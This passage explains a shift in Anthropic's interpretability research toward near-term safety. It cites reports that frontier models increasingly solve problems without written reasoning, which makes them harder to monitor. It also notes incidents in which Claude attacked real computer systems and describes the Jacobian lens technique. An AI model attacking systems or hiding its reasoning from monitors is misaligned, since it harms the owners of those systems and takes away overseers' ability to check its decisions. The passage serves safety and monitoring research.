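Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand how models work. It now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team has helped investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems and it was important to know why the model had made its decisions.

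One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less reliable as a guide. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) also reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Haiku's written steps on the cosine problems could at least be compared with its calculation, but if a model writes no reasoning, a monitor can only look at its actions or its internal activity.

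One newer technique, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation, but does not trace how they lead to the answer. In the October edition of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They released the code and a public demonstration on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, so anyone can try the technique there. Only Anthropic and those it gives access to can use it on Claude, so readers of a Claude system card cannot check the internal evidence for themselves.
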